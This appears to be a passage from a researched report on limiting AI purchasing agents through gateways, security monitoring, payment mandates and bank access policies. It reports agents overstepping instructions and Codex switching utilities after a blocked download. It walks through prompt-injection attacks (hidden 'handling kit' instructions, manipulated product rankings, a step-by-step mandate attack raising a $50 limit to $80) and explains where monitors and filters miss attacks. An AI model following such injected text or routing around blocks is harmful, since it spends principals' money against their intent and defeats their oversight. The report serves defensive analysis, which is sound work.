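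A company can also leave the gateway in test mode. AWS and Google both offer a setting, meant for trying out new rules, that records which calls a policy would have blocked but lets them through. If an administrator never switches it off, the gateway keeps logging violations without blocking them. The opposite mistake is easier to notice, since AWS warns that its gateway denies every tool call if it lacks the permissions it needs to consult the policy.

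### When the gateway is the target

Moving credentials from many agents to one gateway leaves fewer places to steal them from, but it makes the gateway a far more valuable target. Kodathala concedes that an attacker who controls the machine running aiAuthZ defeats the whole design. Such an attacker could use the supplier's credential to place orders and bypass the policy.

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many developers use to send requests to different companies' models. Attackers published versions containing a back door on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Those versions were available for about three hours, during which Kodathala cites an estimate of 47,000 downloads. Many of those may have been automated copies that nobody ran. But a company that installed a compromised version as its gateway would have put the attackers' code in the same program as its keys, and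 could no longer have relied on any policy in that program.

The service that decides whether to allow a call also needs protection. Google's gateway encrypts its connection to a customer's own decision service but doesn't validate the certificate that would prove the right machine is answering, so an impostor could reply "allow" to everything. Google therefore advises companies to keep the service inside their private network.

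Tampering with the log could hide such an attack. aiAuthZ computes a code for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's code, so the codes no longer match if an entry is changed or deleted. Someone with full control of the database could rewrite the log and recompute all the codes to match, and the company would find out only if it had stored a recent code elsewhere.

### Orders that satisfy the policy

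Even a gateway that handles every call and keeps its credentials safe will allow the $450 games console under the policy above. The company could add a list of permitted product codes, which ordinary software can check reliably. This would block the console, and also the handling kit if it had its own product code. But somebody would have to update the list whenever a supplier changed its catalogue, and until they did, the gateway would block purchases such as a new brand of printer paper.

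## What do security monitoring tools add?

A gateway can't check an agent that nobody connected to it, such as one an employee installed without asking. But most companies already run software that looks for intruders on their computers and networks, and vendors are adapting it to agents. Much of this software only records an action and alerts someone, but some can also stop the action from taking effect.

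| Kind of tool | What it observes | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint detection and response (EDR), installed on each computer | Programs, files and connections; with some agents, also prompts and tool calls | A program, a tool call, or the whole computer's network access | Agents in virtual machines or on other companies' servers |
| Network security tool | Which addresses computers contact | A connection | Most encrypted content, laptops away from the company network, models running locally |
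| Browser security tool | Open pages and the text people type or paste | A page or a paste | Anything outside the browser |
| AI traffic filter | Text going into or out of a model | A message or tool result | Attacks that read like ordinary text, and traffic that takes another route |

None of these tools would normally have a record of the $500 limit. They could still help the purchasing company by detecting the hidden instruction behind the "handling kit", or by finding a second, unregistered agent that buys paper with a saved card.

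### How Defender checks a tool call

Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, has a preview feature that inspects agents through hooks, which are points where an agent's software lets another program examine what it is doing. The three hooks Microsoft lists come when the user submits a prompt, before a tool runs, and after the tool responds. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent reads a documentation page with a hidden instruction to send a file of secrets to an outside address. Defender finds the instruction in the tool's response and stops the agent before it sends any data.

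In Block mode, Defender stops the action, while in Audit mode it raises an alert and lets the action continue. Microsoft recommends starting with Audit to see how accurate the detections are, but its documentation gives no detection rate. pisinger's *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* explains that without hooks, Defender can still see what the agent does to the computer, but later and with less context.

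The documentation lists only two supported agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, says companies that use another vendor's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software can't use the feature. Anthropic and GitHub built hooks into these agents that let an outside tool check their calls before they run, so an agent's developer partly determines what others can enforce.

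Defender also has a separate setting for inspecting agents' network traffic, which administrators have to switch on with a script (Appel, *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*). CrowdStrike, another EDR vendor, makes a similar product for Claude Code and for agents built in Microsoft Copilot Studio. The company advertises that the product can stop risky Copilot Studio tool calls before they run (*Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code*, 2026).

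### Finding agents that nobody approved

Monitoring tools have their clearest advantage in finding agents that the company doesn't know about. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server. Microsoft says Defender can discover more than 20 types of local agent on the computers a company manages.

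Home-made agents are harder to find. A working agent can be a script of a few dozen lines, with no installer or product name. Network tools can detect only an encrypted connection, often to a content delivery network that unrelated websites also use. Behaviour doesn't identify an agent either, because a program that installs software packages also keeps a connection open and runs commands. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they act identically but only one of them communicates with an AI model.

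One study built a Windows detector that checks both how a program behaves and which service it contacts. The study tested it on 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads, five times each on one computer. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every harmless workload that behaved like an agent. The new detector flagged none of these and found every agent in most runs.

That test was small, and the detector can miss agents. It scans once an hour, and when a service is behind a shared delivery network, it can identify the AI provider only during the one to five minutes that Windows stores the site's name. It detected an intermittently active agent in about one scan in three. It would probably miss an employee's home-made script that ordered paper in a few seconds each morning.

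When the detector finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking without visibility pushes people towards channels that are harder to see.

### Harmless agents that look like intruders

Monitoring software can also connect actions that look harmless separately. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent can combine authorised steps into an outcome nobody intended. For example, the purchasing agent's gateway policy would permit an order for six boxes and then another for five. A monitoring tool with records of both orders could flag them together, but the second might already be on its way by then.

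Monitoring agents is difficult because their normal work often resembles an attack. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of records from the security company's customers in June 2026. Rules against stealing credentials made up 56.2% of the blocking-rule hits that agents caused, counted per machine. A popular add-on for browser automation set off many of these by decrypting the browser's stored credentials. Sophos considers that use almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule was right to block it.

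In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official site using a Windows utility that intruders often misuse for downloads, and Sophos blocked it. After several more attempts over ten minutes, Codex switched to a second utility that intruders also often misuse, and Sophos blocked that too. Trying one tool after another used to be a good sign of a human attacker. Sophos reports that harmless agents now do it routinely, so some of its rules will need adjusting.

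If staff decide something is wrong, they can cut off a computer or an account. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* lists isolation and removal as responses. Isolating the office manager's laptop would stop an agent running on it, along with the rest of her work. It wouldn't stop an agent running in the cloud, or cancel an order that the supplier had already accepted.

### Isolation hides the agent from the monitor

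A company may have to choose between containing an agent and monitoring it. When Anthropic offered Cowork to large companies, their security teams asked why their endpoint detection and response (EDR) software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that isolates the agent's code from the rest of the computer also keeps the EDR software out. Anthropic explained in May 2026 that the software can detect only one opaque process. Administrators could retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledged that this was not the same as live monitoring.

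Anthropic has since narrowed the gap. Its *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a real-time stream of events that companies can send to their own monitoring systems. The stream records each tool call, whether it succeeded and whether a person approved it, and links all the events that followed from one prompt. It omits prompt text and tool inputs by default. Companies can add them for most sessions started from the desktop app, but not for those started on the web or a phone. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a beta service that gives Enterprise customers transcripts of whole sessions.

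These records come from Anthropic's own software, whereas an EDR observes the agent independently. They also can't stop anything by themselves, because the event for a completed call arrives after it has run. Anthropic confirms that EDR software still can't inspect the virtual machine or observe cloud sessions.

But the blind spot is smaller than it was. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, Cowork now reads files and fetches web pages from outside the virtual machine, where an EDR can presumably monitor it. An EDR would record more of the agent's commands if they also ran directly on the computer, as Sophos's records of Claude Code show, but a mistake or an attack could then do more damage.

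### Can a filter recognise an attack?

An AI traffic filter reads text on its way to or from a model and tries to detect attacks. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026) lists 17 such products. Cloudflare's filter flags prompt injection and personal data in traffic to its customers' AI applications. Microsoft's Prompt Shields looks for attacks in users' prompts and in documents, and a preview version can scan some tool responses.

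OpenAI says these filters usually miss fully developed attacks and often lack the context needed to recognise one. In the purchasing agent's case, one supplier's page might require a minimum order of five boxes, and another's a handling kit with every order. A filter that has only the page can't easily distinguish the first, a real condition of sale, from the second, a fraud.

Vendors reply that access controls miss risks that only inspection can catch. Palo Alto Networks' *What It Takes to Secure Claude Cowork Across the AI Enterprise* gives two examples. In one, access controls confirm that an employee may use an AI tool, but nothing checks whether the model should see the information she gives it. In the other, a scheduled task collects competitors' prices from the web, and hidden instructions on a site cause the agent to change local files while nobody is watching.

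Some test results support the vendors. In SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks*, nine of 12 firewalls for web applications stopped every prompt injection in the test, and the lowest score was 35%. But these products mainly protect an application from incoming requests, and the purchasing agent's problem is text on pages it fetches itself.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports a more relevant test, which covered 15 downloadable detectors but no commercial services. Liu planted attacks in some of the text that tools return to agents in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the customer-service simulation τ-bench. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and code. The first column of figures below shows the share of harmless tasks that each detector would interrupt with a false alarm at its default setting. For the other three columns,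 Liu adjusted each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless texts.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks interrupted | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

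PIGuard's developers trained it on more than 1,000 examples from the BIPIA benchmark, which explains its high score on that benchmark. On AgentDojo, another benchmark, it flagged the harmless message "Password updated". A company that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would have had a filter that interrupted most ordinary tasks and, once adjusted to stop doing so, caught almost no attacks.

Liu also gave two general-purpose models the user's request to see whether more context would help. The models caught between 54% and 78% of attacks in the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best specialised detector. Both were small and were tested with only one prompt, so a stronger model might do better.

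The results show that "usually miss" is too strong for the best detectors and for standard attacks. But OpenAI's claim is about attacks refined to get past detectors. Liu tested only fixed, published attacks and regards the detection rates as upper bounds, because an attacker who targeted a particular detector would lower them.

Even a good filter can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 pages the purchasing agent reads contains an attack, and the filter catches 82% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate. In 10,000 pages, it would catch about 8 of the 10 attacks and flag about 100 harmless pages, so only about one alert in 13 would be real. If each alert stops an order until someone checks it, staff may start approving them without looking.

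Vendors' own figures rarely settle how much security monitoring tools add. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) announced a test of AI firewalls in March and described vendors' earlier claims about them as self-reported. Products lose marks in the test if they block an attack without logging it, because staff then can't investigate.

### Why the log of an attack can look normal

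Suppose the hidden instruction works, and the agent orders eight boxes of paper for $384 and a $90 handling kit. The gateway's log records the time, the office manager's name, the agent, the "create order" tool, an approved supplier, a total of $474 and the decision to allow the order. A legitimate order could produce the same entry. If the log also lists the items, someone may wonder about the kit, but the log wouldn't show that an attack caused the purchase.

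The evidence was on the product page, which the log of the call doesn't include and the attacker can change afterwards. Anthropic makes the same point about stolen data, noting that once a poisoned tool result has misled the agent, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

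Several research systems try to record why an agent acted. *ADR* (2026) describes software that reads the session files that Claude Code, Cursor and Cline store, then links each prompt to the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their outcomes. An investigator could use such a record to see that the office manager had asked only for paper. *EPISTEME* (2026) proposes that a coding agent's runtime refuse any command unless the model first declares what kind of action it is, so that software can compare the declaration with what happens. This would catch a command that does more than the model declared, but it would find no mismatch if the model treated the kit as compulsory, declared a purchase and then made one.

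A record of the user's request also doesn't help if the attacker wrote the request, as in Anthropic's exercise with the tricked employee. When staff later shared the exercise's prompt on Slack to discuss it, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the thread so it would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

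## How do payment networks limit what an agent can spend?

An order that gets past the gateway and the monitoring tools still has to be paid for. If the purchasing agent pays by card, several companies handle the charge, and each can decline it. These companies don't know what the office manager asked for, but they know the exact amount of the charge. The bank that issued the card can also add up what the agent has spent on it at all three suppliers.

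### How a card payment is approved

When the agent enters a card number at a supplier's checkout, the request for payment takes this route, usually within seconds:

| Party | What it does | Why it might decline |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant (the supplier) | Sends the amount and card details to its acquirer | It suspects fraud |
| Acquirer, the bank or processor that handles the supplier's card sales | Forwards the request with a code for the supplier's line of business | The request is faulty or breaks the acquirer's rules |
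| Network, such as Visa or Mastercard | Routes the request to the issuing bank | The card credential is invalid |
| Issuing bank | Checks the account and replies | The charge breaks a limit, or looks like fraud |

The reply returns by the same route, and the money moves later. The request normally contains the total and the supplier's name but not the items, so the bank can't tell $450 of paper from a $450 games console.

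A company can attach its own limits to an agent's card. Ramp, which sells virtual cards, explains in *Virtual cards for AI agents* (2026) that each one is a separate card number created for one agent. The issuer checks each charge against a limit per purchase, a running total, permitted merchant categories, permitted regions and the number of purchases in a given period, and declines the charge if any check fails. For example, a company could set limits of $500 per purchase and $2,000 per month, and both would apply whatever the model wrote.

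The list of suppliers is harder to enforce with category codes. A code describes the shop, so a rule that allowed only stationers would admit thousands of them, and would still let an approved stationer sell the agent a games console. To enforce the list, the company needs a rule that allows only named merchants. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* lists merchant restrictions among the controls on the corporate cards that fintech companies now offer for agents.

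A card's spending limit also applies only to charges on that card. Many suppliers let regular business customers buy on account and pay an invoice later. If the agent can choose that option at checkout, the bank never receives a charge to decline.

### What changes when an agent has its own token

An issuing bank can apply special rules to an agent only if it can recognise one. When a customer gives an agent a card number, the charge looks much like any other online purchase. JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents that shop this way, but executives at other large banks consider them difficult or impossible to spot, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*.

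Visa and Mastercard want agents to use network tokens instead. These are substitute card numbers that the network can match to the real card, not the OAuth tokens that identity providers issue. Apple Pay already uses them. Tokens for agents also carry data such as what the customer wants to buy, the spending limit and whether the agent is trusted. Mastercard's tokens can also be linked to merchant restrictions and expiry dates, according to People Matters' *The next money war is here*. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants each token to represent the card the customer chose, so that the controls on that account still apply.

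Mastercard's Agent Pay programme registers agents before they can use these tokens. The agent pays with a token and a security code that changes. Both fit into the ordinary card fields on a checkout page, so the shop doesn't need new software. A Mastercard executive said in MarketBeat's *Mastercard Sees Healthy Q4 Spending, but Stronger Dollar Adds Revenue Headwind* that most issuing banks are also ready if their cards can be tokenised.

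Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol works earlier, while the agent is still on the shop's website. The agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, using the same general approach as Web Bot Auth, a method for identifying automated visitors. The shop, or the company that delivers its web pages, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, as VentureBeat explains. This helps the shop tell a legitimate agent from a malicious bot, but it doesn't check what the agent orders.

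### How a mandate works

A mandate is a signed record of what a customer has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. In 2025, Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is built around mandates. More than 60 firms supported it, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines a checkout mandate, which covers the items, and a payment mandate, which covers the money. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before there is a basket, and a closed one authorises a single finished basket. A customer who is present can look at the basket and sign the closed mandates directly. If the agent is to shop alone, the process has more steps:

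1. The customer approves the open mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that a language model must not control. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the finished checkout.
3. The agent signs the closed mandates. Both contain a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the checkout, which ties them to that basket.
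4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the company's card details, compares the payment mandates with the limits. If they match, it releases a payment credential. The card network may check them as well.
5. The shop checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this purchase.

Ordinary code has to make all these checks, even if the shop or the wallet uses an AI agent to communicate. The charge then goes to the issuing bank as usual, because AP2 doesn't change how networks and issuers process payments (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Mandate*).

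Mastercard maintains a similar draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026). The credential provider signs a record of the customer's identity that lasts about a year. The customer signs the limits, which last between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent signs each purchase, for which it has about five minutes. The agent's part is split so that the network receives the payment details and the shop receives the basket. Software can enforce limits on the amount and on who gets paid, but not on a product's name, brand or size, which are included only for information. Mastercard has added Verifiable Intent to Agent Pay.

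### A mandate for the purchasing agent

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits that an open payment mandate can contain. With those, the purchasing company could write its rules for December 2026 like this, in simplified form:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent key | The purchasing agent's public key |
| Allowed payees | Supplier A, supplier B, supplier C |
| Amount range | 0 to 50,000 cents |
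| Budget | 200,000 cents in total |
| Recurrence | The agent may reuse the mandate |
| Expiry | End of 31 December |

Suppose the agent has already spent $960 that month and places two more orders with supplier A, each for ten boxes of paper. The supplier adds a delivery charge to the second order.

| | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Total in the signed checkout | 48,000 cents | 51,500 cents |
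| Allowed payee? | Yes | Yes |
| Within the amount range? | Yes | No |
| December total if approved | 144,000 cents | 195,500 cents |
| Result | Credential released | Declined |

The wallet returns a signed rejection for the second order and releases no credential, so the order fails before any charge reaches the bank. Unlike the gateway, the wallet checks the total the shop signed, which includes delivery.

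The wallet can also enforce the monthly limit, since it handles the orders to all three suppliers. But the company has to define that limit carefully. Dakota, a payments company, offers both a shared monthly budget and a separate budget for each payee. If someone chose separate budgets and entered $2,000, the agent could spend $6,000 a month, and adding a fourth supplier would raise that to $8,000. Dakota's months also follow Coordinated Universal Time, so an order placed in California at 5 p.m. on 31 December would count towards January.

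Leaving out a limit is worse than defining it badly. In AP2, the list of payees is optional, and an agent whose mandate has no list can pay anyone. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, which is to deny access unless it is explicitly allowed.

The games console and the "handling kit" would pass here too, unless the company restricted the items in the checkout mandate. But AP2 makes the merchant responsible for checking that mandate, and the merchant gains from selling the kit.

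### Attacks that leave every signature valid

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. They hid an instruction in one product's description to rank that product first. The agent ranked the products sensibly in ten trials without the instruction, but put the planted product first in all ten trials that included it. In six of those, that choice clearly contradicted the user's request. AP2 protects a purchase from alteration after approval, but this attack happened before approval, so the mandates remained valid.

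In a further ten trials, the researchers posed as a malicious user and tried to obtain other people's stored details. They succeeded twice.

The ranking result comes from one request and one model. That model is much older than those that resist injection well today, so the success rate would probably be lower now. The tests also used the mode in which the customer approves the basket, and an attentive customer could have rejected the wrong shoes. An agent that buys alone under an open mandate wouldn't have that protection.

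Aviv and colleagues attacked the open mandate itself. No complete public AP2 system was available, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering the eight threats they had rated most serious, out of 48. In one, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. An update to the agent's prompts weakens the part that compares each mandate with the user's request. It now accepts a deviation if the circumstances seem to justify one.
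2. A dishonest shop's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom".
3. The shop's quoting tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The agent copies this into the mandate, which therefore allows $80 and has no restriction on who gets paid.
4. The user sees the $80 ceiling and the shop's explanation, gets no warning from the agent, and approves.
5. The shop charges $80 for the camera.

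Every signature is genuine, and the charge is within the mandate. The attack needs a lot to go wrong, including a faulty update and a user who accepts a higher figure than the one they typed. The proposed remedy is for the trusted surface to display the exact maximum and use ordinary code to reject any amount above the user's limit. The purchasing company has a simpler defence because its limits don't change between orders. A finance manager can write the mandate by hand before the agent reads any supplier's page.

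In another demonstration, a shop's competitor registered a tool with almost the same name as the official price-quoting tool. Some of the agent's requests went to the competitor, which learned the details of live transactions and used them to call tools reserved for the credential provider. AP2 didn't prevent this because it signs mandates and receipts but not the tool calls between them.

AP2's sample code has more ordinary faults. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) counts 14 vulnerabilities in version 0.2.0, including a gap between checking a payment token and marking it as used, which two simultaneous requests might exploit. In a live test, a shop's server answered a client that had not proved its identity. The paper attributes some of the faults to the specification and argues that the specification leaves limits on payees unenforced. The specification does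 require credential providers and networks to check every limit in a payment mandate, so the disagreement may be about whether anything forces them to comply. A company can test whether its own wallet enforces these limits by trying to pay a supplier that the mandate doesn't allow.

### Other ways for an agent to pay

OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, it connects an AI assistant directly to a shop's checkout, and the assistant gives the shop a "shared payment token" instead of the card number. The token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time, so the payment processor can refuse a charge above that amount. This would work for the $500 limit but not, on its own, for the $2,000 one.

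Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, developed x402 for much smaller payments, such as a few cents for a piece of data. It is named after the web status code "402 Payment Required". The server answers the agent's request with a price, the agent sends a signed payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital currency tied to an ordinary one), and the server checks the payment and delivers the data. The basic exchange has no issuing bank to decline a payment, so the agent's wallet or the software around it has to enforce the limit. Nevermined, which makes payment software for agents, has specified an extension that adds delegated spending permissions.

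Mastercard introduced a rival service, Agent Pay for Machines, in June 2026. It handles payments as small as fractions of a cent and can settle them by card or stablecoin. When payments are that small, a cap on each one does little, so the limit that matters is on the running total. An agent paying a tenth of a cent at a time would never reach a $500 cap on single purchases, but it would spend $2,000 after two million of them.

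### The dispute over one-time card numbers

Stripe has another method for cards that can't yet use agentic tokens, including those from JPMorgan Chase, which has been slow to adopt the tokens. Its Link wallet creates a virtual card for a single purchase, with a limit equal to the price. Just after the purchase goes through, Stripe charges the same amount to the customer's real card.

This caps the purchase tightly, since a shop that tried to add $35 for delivery would exceed the card's limit. But it also makes the customer's own bank less able to enforce limits, because the bank receives the charge from Stripe after the sale, when declining it no longer stops the order.

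Shops object to the virtual card because the networks class it as a commercial card, which on average costs shops more to accept than the customer's own card. Some merchant executives also complain that temporary cards make returns difficult to process.

On Mastercard's third-quarter earnings call, its chief executive, Michael Miebach, rejected one-time numbers as a solution. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, Mastercard regards them as a choice by payment processors on the way to full tokenisation, which it supports through Agent Pay or an equivalent. Mastercard has a commercial interest in full tokenisation because it charges for token services in most markets.

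The case against virtual cards is weaker for business purchases. A company's own card is probably a commercial one already, so the complaint about fees mostly doesn't apply. Mastercard itself sees possible uses for virtual cards in payments between businesses. The Paypers' *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI agent payments* reports that Corpay, a business payments company, launched a product in July that lets agents generate virtual cards for a specific purpose, such as paying a supplier.

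### Know Your Agent

Banks must verify who their customers are, a duty called "know your customer". "Know Your Agent" extends the idea to software, and means establishing which agent is acting, who authorised it and what its limits are. Without that information, a bank may mistake a legitimate agent for an attack, because agents work around the clock and retry quickly when a payment fails. PYMNTS's *FIS Debuts Agentic Commerce Tool for Issuers* describes a product announced in January 2026 by FIS, which sells payment technology to banks. The product gives issuing banks this data so they can identify and authorise agents' purchases.

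Mastercard wants to judge agents by their record as well as their identity. In Business Standard's *In an AI world, compromised security will lead to fraud*, Matthew Driver describes keeping a registry of agents and monitoring 18 or 19 variables, including whether an agent's behaviour drifts over time and whether it leads to more disputes than other agents do. An agent that performs badly could face a review or penalties.

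That could remove a dangerous product from the network, but it would do little to enforce one company's limits. A single $90 handling kit would barely change such statistics, and the company that bought it might not notice the purchase, and so might not dispute it.

There is also very little data so far. Mastercard said in its third-quarter call that the number of purchases by agents was growing every week but was not yet significant. Around the start of December, an executive still called the activity "not yet material". Some payment executives report more returns than with ordinary shopping, and more fraud, such as agents buying from fake shops that never deliver. They haven't published rates, and early rates based on so few purchases may not be typical.

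### Who bears the loss?

Under card rules, liability for a charge depends on whether the cardholder authorised it. In the US, federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, though a bank can agree different terms with a business that has ten or more employee cards. If a thief stole the purchasing agent's card number and used it online, the company would normally get its money back. The issuing bank could often recover the money from the shop that accepted the card.

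A bad purchase by the company's own agent is different, because the company gave the agent the card. Some bank executives say their banks plan to treat this like lending a card to a relative or friend. The company would then have to pay for the games console and ask the supplier for a refund. It could still dispute an order that never arrived, as with any card purchase.

It is less clear who pays if an agent exceeds its instructions or an attacker misleads it. TechCentral's *Mastercard bets billions on the tech that could eat its lunch* reports that Mastercard, when asked about fraudulent or mistaken purchases by agents, said liability would depend on the transaction, the parties and the applicable law. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce*, a November report on payments between businesses, also leaves open who pays for mistakes made by a company's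 agent.

Mandates should make some of these disputes easier to settle. If a wallet wrongly let the $515 order through, the signed limit would show that the company had never authorised that amount. But the mandate could also weaken the company's case over the handling kit. That order totalled $474, and the mandate would show that the company had approved purchases of that size from that supplier. Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent specifies how to resolve a dispute, so banks and networks would have to decide how much weight to give a mandate.

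Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, written by lawyers, predicts that such cases will depend on whether anyone can prove what the customer authorised. It advises companies to check now whether their contracts with agent platforms and payment processors entitle them to the agent's logs and records of intent.

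## Why do banks and online shops set their own limits on outside agents?

A card's spending limit doesn't cover payments made without the card. Suppose one of the three suppliers invoices the purchasing company monthly. The agent might try to sign in to the company's online banking to pay by bank transfer, but the bank can refuse to let it in. Banks and shops run the systems where an agent's action takes effect, so they can stop an action that the model provider, the operator and the gateway have all allowed. In October 2026, several of the largest US banks announced that they were doing so.

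### What the banks announced

Some people gave their banking passwords to agents like Muse, which Meta had launched in September. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*.

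A legal update in the National Law Review (2026) compares the policies of four firms, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* covers Bank of America.

| Firm | Date | Policy on outside agents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | May not log in with a customer's credentials, move money or pay bills | Reading balances and similar data through providers such as Plaid |
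| Bank of America | 14 October | Restricts access, and wants a person to authorise any money leaving an account | Reading data through authorised connections |
| Charles Schwab, a brokerage | 16 October | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in or move money | Plans its own connections for reading data |
| Citigroup | 16 October | May not log in to accounts or make transactions on its platforms | Limited reading through certain providers |
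| Wells Fargo | Terms effective 24 November | No outright block, but the customer bears the risk | Use of agents, which the bank may limit or end |

Morgan Stanley has also begun blocking outside agents. Axios reported on 22 October that some agents in customers' accounts appeared to have gone beyond their instructions, and some had contacted bank call centres. But Morgan Stanley said it had not observed any rogue agents on its platforms, and Gulf News found no confirmed report of a customer losing money. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company blocks attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. That is very few for a large brokerage, though Schwab can only count the agents it detects.

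Wells Fargo's new terms state that customers use agents "at your own risk". The bank treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer and accepts no duty to monitor what agents do. Its own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), uses milder wording, telling customers that an agent's requests "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

JPMorgan Chase's customers will carry a similar risk despite the block. Under an agreement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does. If an agent got past the block and paid $4,800 on a $480 invoice, the bank could treat the payment as authorised by the customer. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that lawyers expect such cases to test the limits of consumer protection law.

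The restrictions are not universal. Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that some smaller banks were giving agents access to accounts by November.

### What a shared password gives an agent

If the company's finance manager gives the agent her banking password so that it can pay the supplier's invoice, the agent can do everything she can, and the records show only her name, as with the office manager's borrowed login at a supplier. At a bank, that may include paying strangers and running the payroll, and the bank doesn't enforce the $500 limit.

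A customer who lets an agent use her account also weakens the bank's other checks. A one-time code is meant to show that she is present, but she can pass the code to the agent, or sign in herself and let it take over. If the agent runs on her computer, it connects from her internet address too.

Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, said in June that he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his own (American Banker, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). But a banking industry source told Reuters in October that banks typically spot and block agents using customers' credentials. Neither gave a detection rate, and banks can't easily measure one, because an agent they fail to recognise looks like a customer in their records.

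Banks already have better ways for people to share access than giving out a password. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) lets a customer appoint a delegate who signs in with a separate username. The delegate may have "View Only" access or permission to make specified transactions, and the customer can end either. An agent that uses the customer's own password bypasses this system.

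### A connection the bank controls

Schwab plans to offer MCP servers through which a customer's AI model can check balances and do research. The model could call only the functions Schwab provides, and none of them would move money. A hidden instruction to transfer $5,000 would therefore fail even if the model tried to follow it.

IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the connection would be read-only because of the permissions Schwab applies, not because of MCP itself. Another bank could use the same standard to let agents make payments. Read-only access still leaves some risk, since an agent that can read a company's balance can be tricked into revealing it.

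Robinhood, another brokerage, lets agents trade, but only from a separate account. The customer can set firm spending limits and shut the agent off with one tap, but Robinhood still makes the customer responsible for whatever the agent orders. The purchasing company could set up something similar at its own bank by opening an account for the agent, with no overdraft, and topping it up to $2,000 at the start of each month. The agent could then never spend more than $2,000 a month from that account, even if every other check failed.

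Companies may find it easier than households to give an agent limited access to a bank account. Ward says corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money through direct connections. If the purchasing company's bank offers such a connection, the company's agent could perhaps pay invoices without holding a password. The bank would still need to support the limits the company wants, such as restricting payments to three payees.

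### How a site recognises an agent

Websites have long relied on automated visitors to follow their rules and identify themselves accurately. A file called robots.txt lists the pages they should avoid, but obeying it is voluntary. Browsers and bots also send a name with each request, but any program can claim to be Chrome (Srinivasan, 2026, *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*).

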